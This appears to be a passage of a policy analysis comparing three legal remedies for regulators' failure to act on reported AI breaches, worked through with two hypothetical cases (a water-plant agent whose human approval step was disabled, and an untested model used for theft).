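- **Decisions by a deadline:** the regulator has 60 days to decide what to do about a reported breach and give reasons, and a court can enforce the deadline. Nobody gets damages.
- **Damages for recklessness:** victims can claim up to £50,000 each if the regulator recklessly ignored a breach. It has no duty to give reasons.
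- **No-fault compensation:** a fund paid for by developers covers 80% of victims' losses if the regulator knew of the breach and left it uncorrected. Nobody has to prove that the regulator was at fault.

In the first hypothetical case, an AI agent controls the chemicals at a water treatment plant, and the law requires a person to approve every change. On 1 March 2029, an engineer reports that the developer has switched off the approval step. An official at the regulator writes that someone could be poisoned, but does nothing because the developer is about to announce a large investment. On 1 September, the agent adds too much of a chemical, injuring 40 people, who lose £100,000 each.

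In the second case, a researcher reports on 1 March that a developer has released a model without a required test of its hacking abilities. The regulator's ten investigators are all working on another model, which criminals have already used to shut down a hospital. In April, the regulator tells the developer to run the test, explains to the researcher why it is not doing more, and sets a review for June. On 1 May, thieves use the untested model to steal £2,000 from each of 2,000 people.

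The total loss is £4 million in both cases, and neither developer can pay.

| Package | Water plant | Stolen money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions by a deadline | The regulator must decide by 30 April, 124 days before the accident. Victims get nothing if the accident still happens. | The regulator has met its duty. Victims get nothing. |
| Damages for recklessness | Victims probably win £50,000 each, or £2 million in total, after a lawsuit. | The claim fails because the regulator had a good reason. |
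| No-fault compensation | Victims get £80,000 each, or £3.2 million in total. | Victims get £1,600 each, or £3.2 million in total. |

The deadline has the best chance of preventing the poisoning. The official would have to write down a reason for doing nothing, and a forthcoming investment would look terrible as that reason. If he ignored the deadline, the engineer would have four months to get a court order requiring a decision. The court couldn't make the regulator switch off the agent, but a regulator forced to decide would find it hard to justify leaving it running.

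Damages for recklessness might also have prompted the official to act, if he had thought about them in March. But the victims' claim depends heavily on his note about poisoning, and a more careful official wouldn't have written it. This package rightly protects the regulator in the second case, although the regulator may still have to answer 2,000 claims before a judge dismisses them.

The fund is the best option for victims and treats both groups alike, which is fair because they had no control over the regulator's reasons. But it gives the regulator little incentive to do better. It could even make matters worse if payments depended on the regulator confirming that it had left a breach uncorrected, since the regulator might avoid confirming it. An independent assessor should decide whether that happened. The fund would also need a limit on total payments, so victims of a very large disaster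 would get much less than 80%.

If a legislature could adopt only one package, it should choose decisions by a deadline. This package costs little, interferes least with the regulator's priorities, and works while there is still time to prevent harm. The Scottish pavement shows how a regulator might evade it, so a court should be able to reject reasons that could apply to any breach. Damages for recklessness would be a useful addition for cases like the water plant. A fund makes most sense for people with serious injuries, who need money soon and may never be able to prove what an official knew. Britain eventually compensated most London Capital & Finance investors without making them prove fault, but ministers designed that scheme only after the company had collapsed. An AI fund should have its rules and money in place before anyone needs it.
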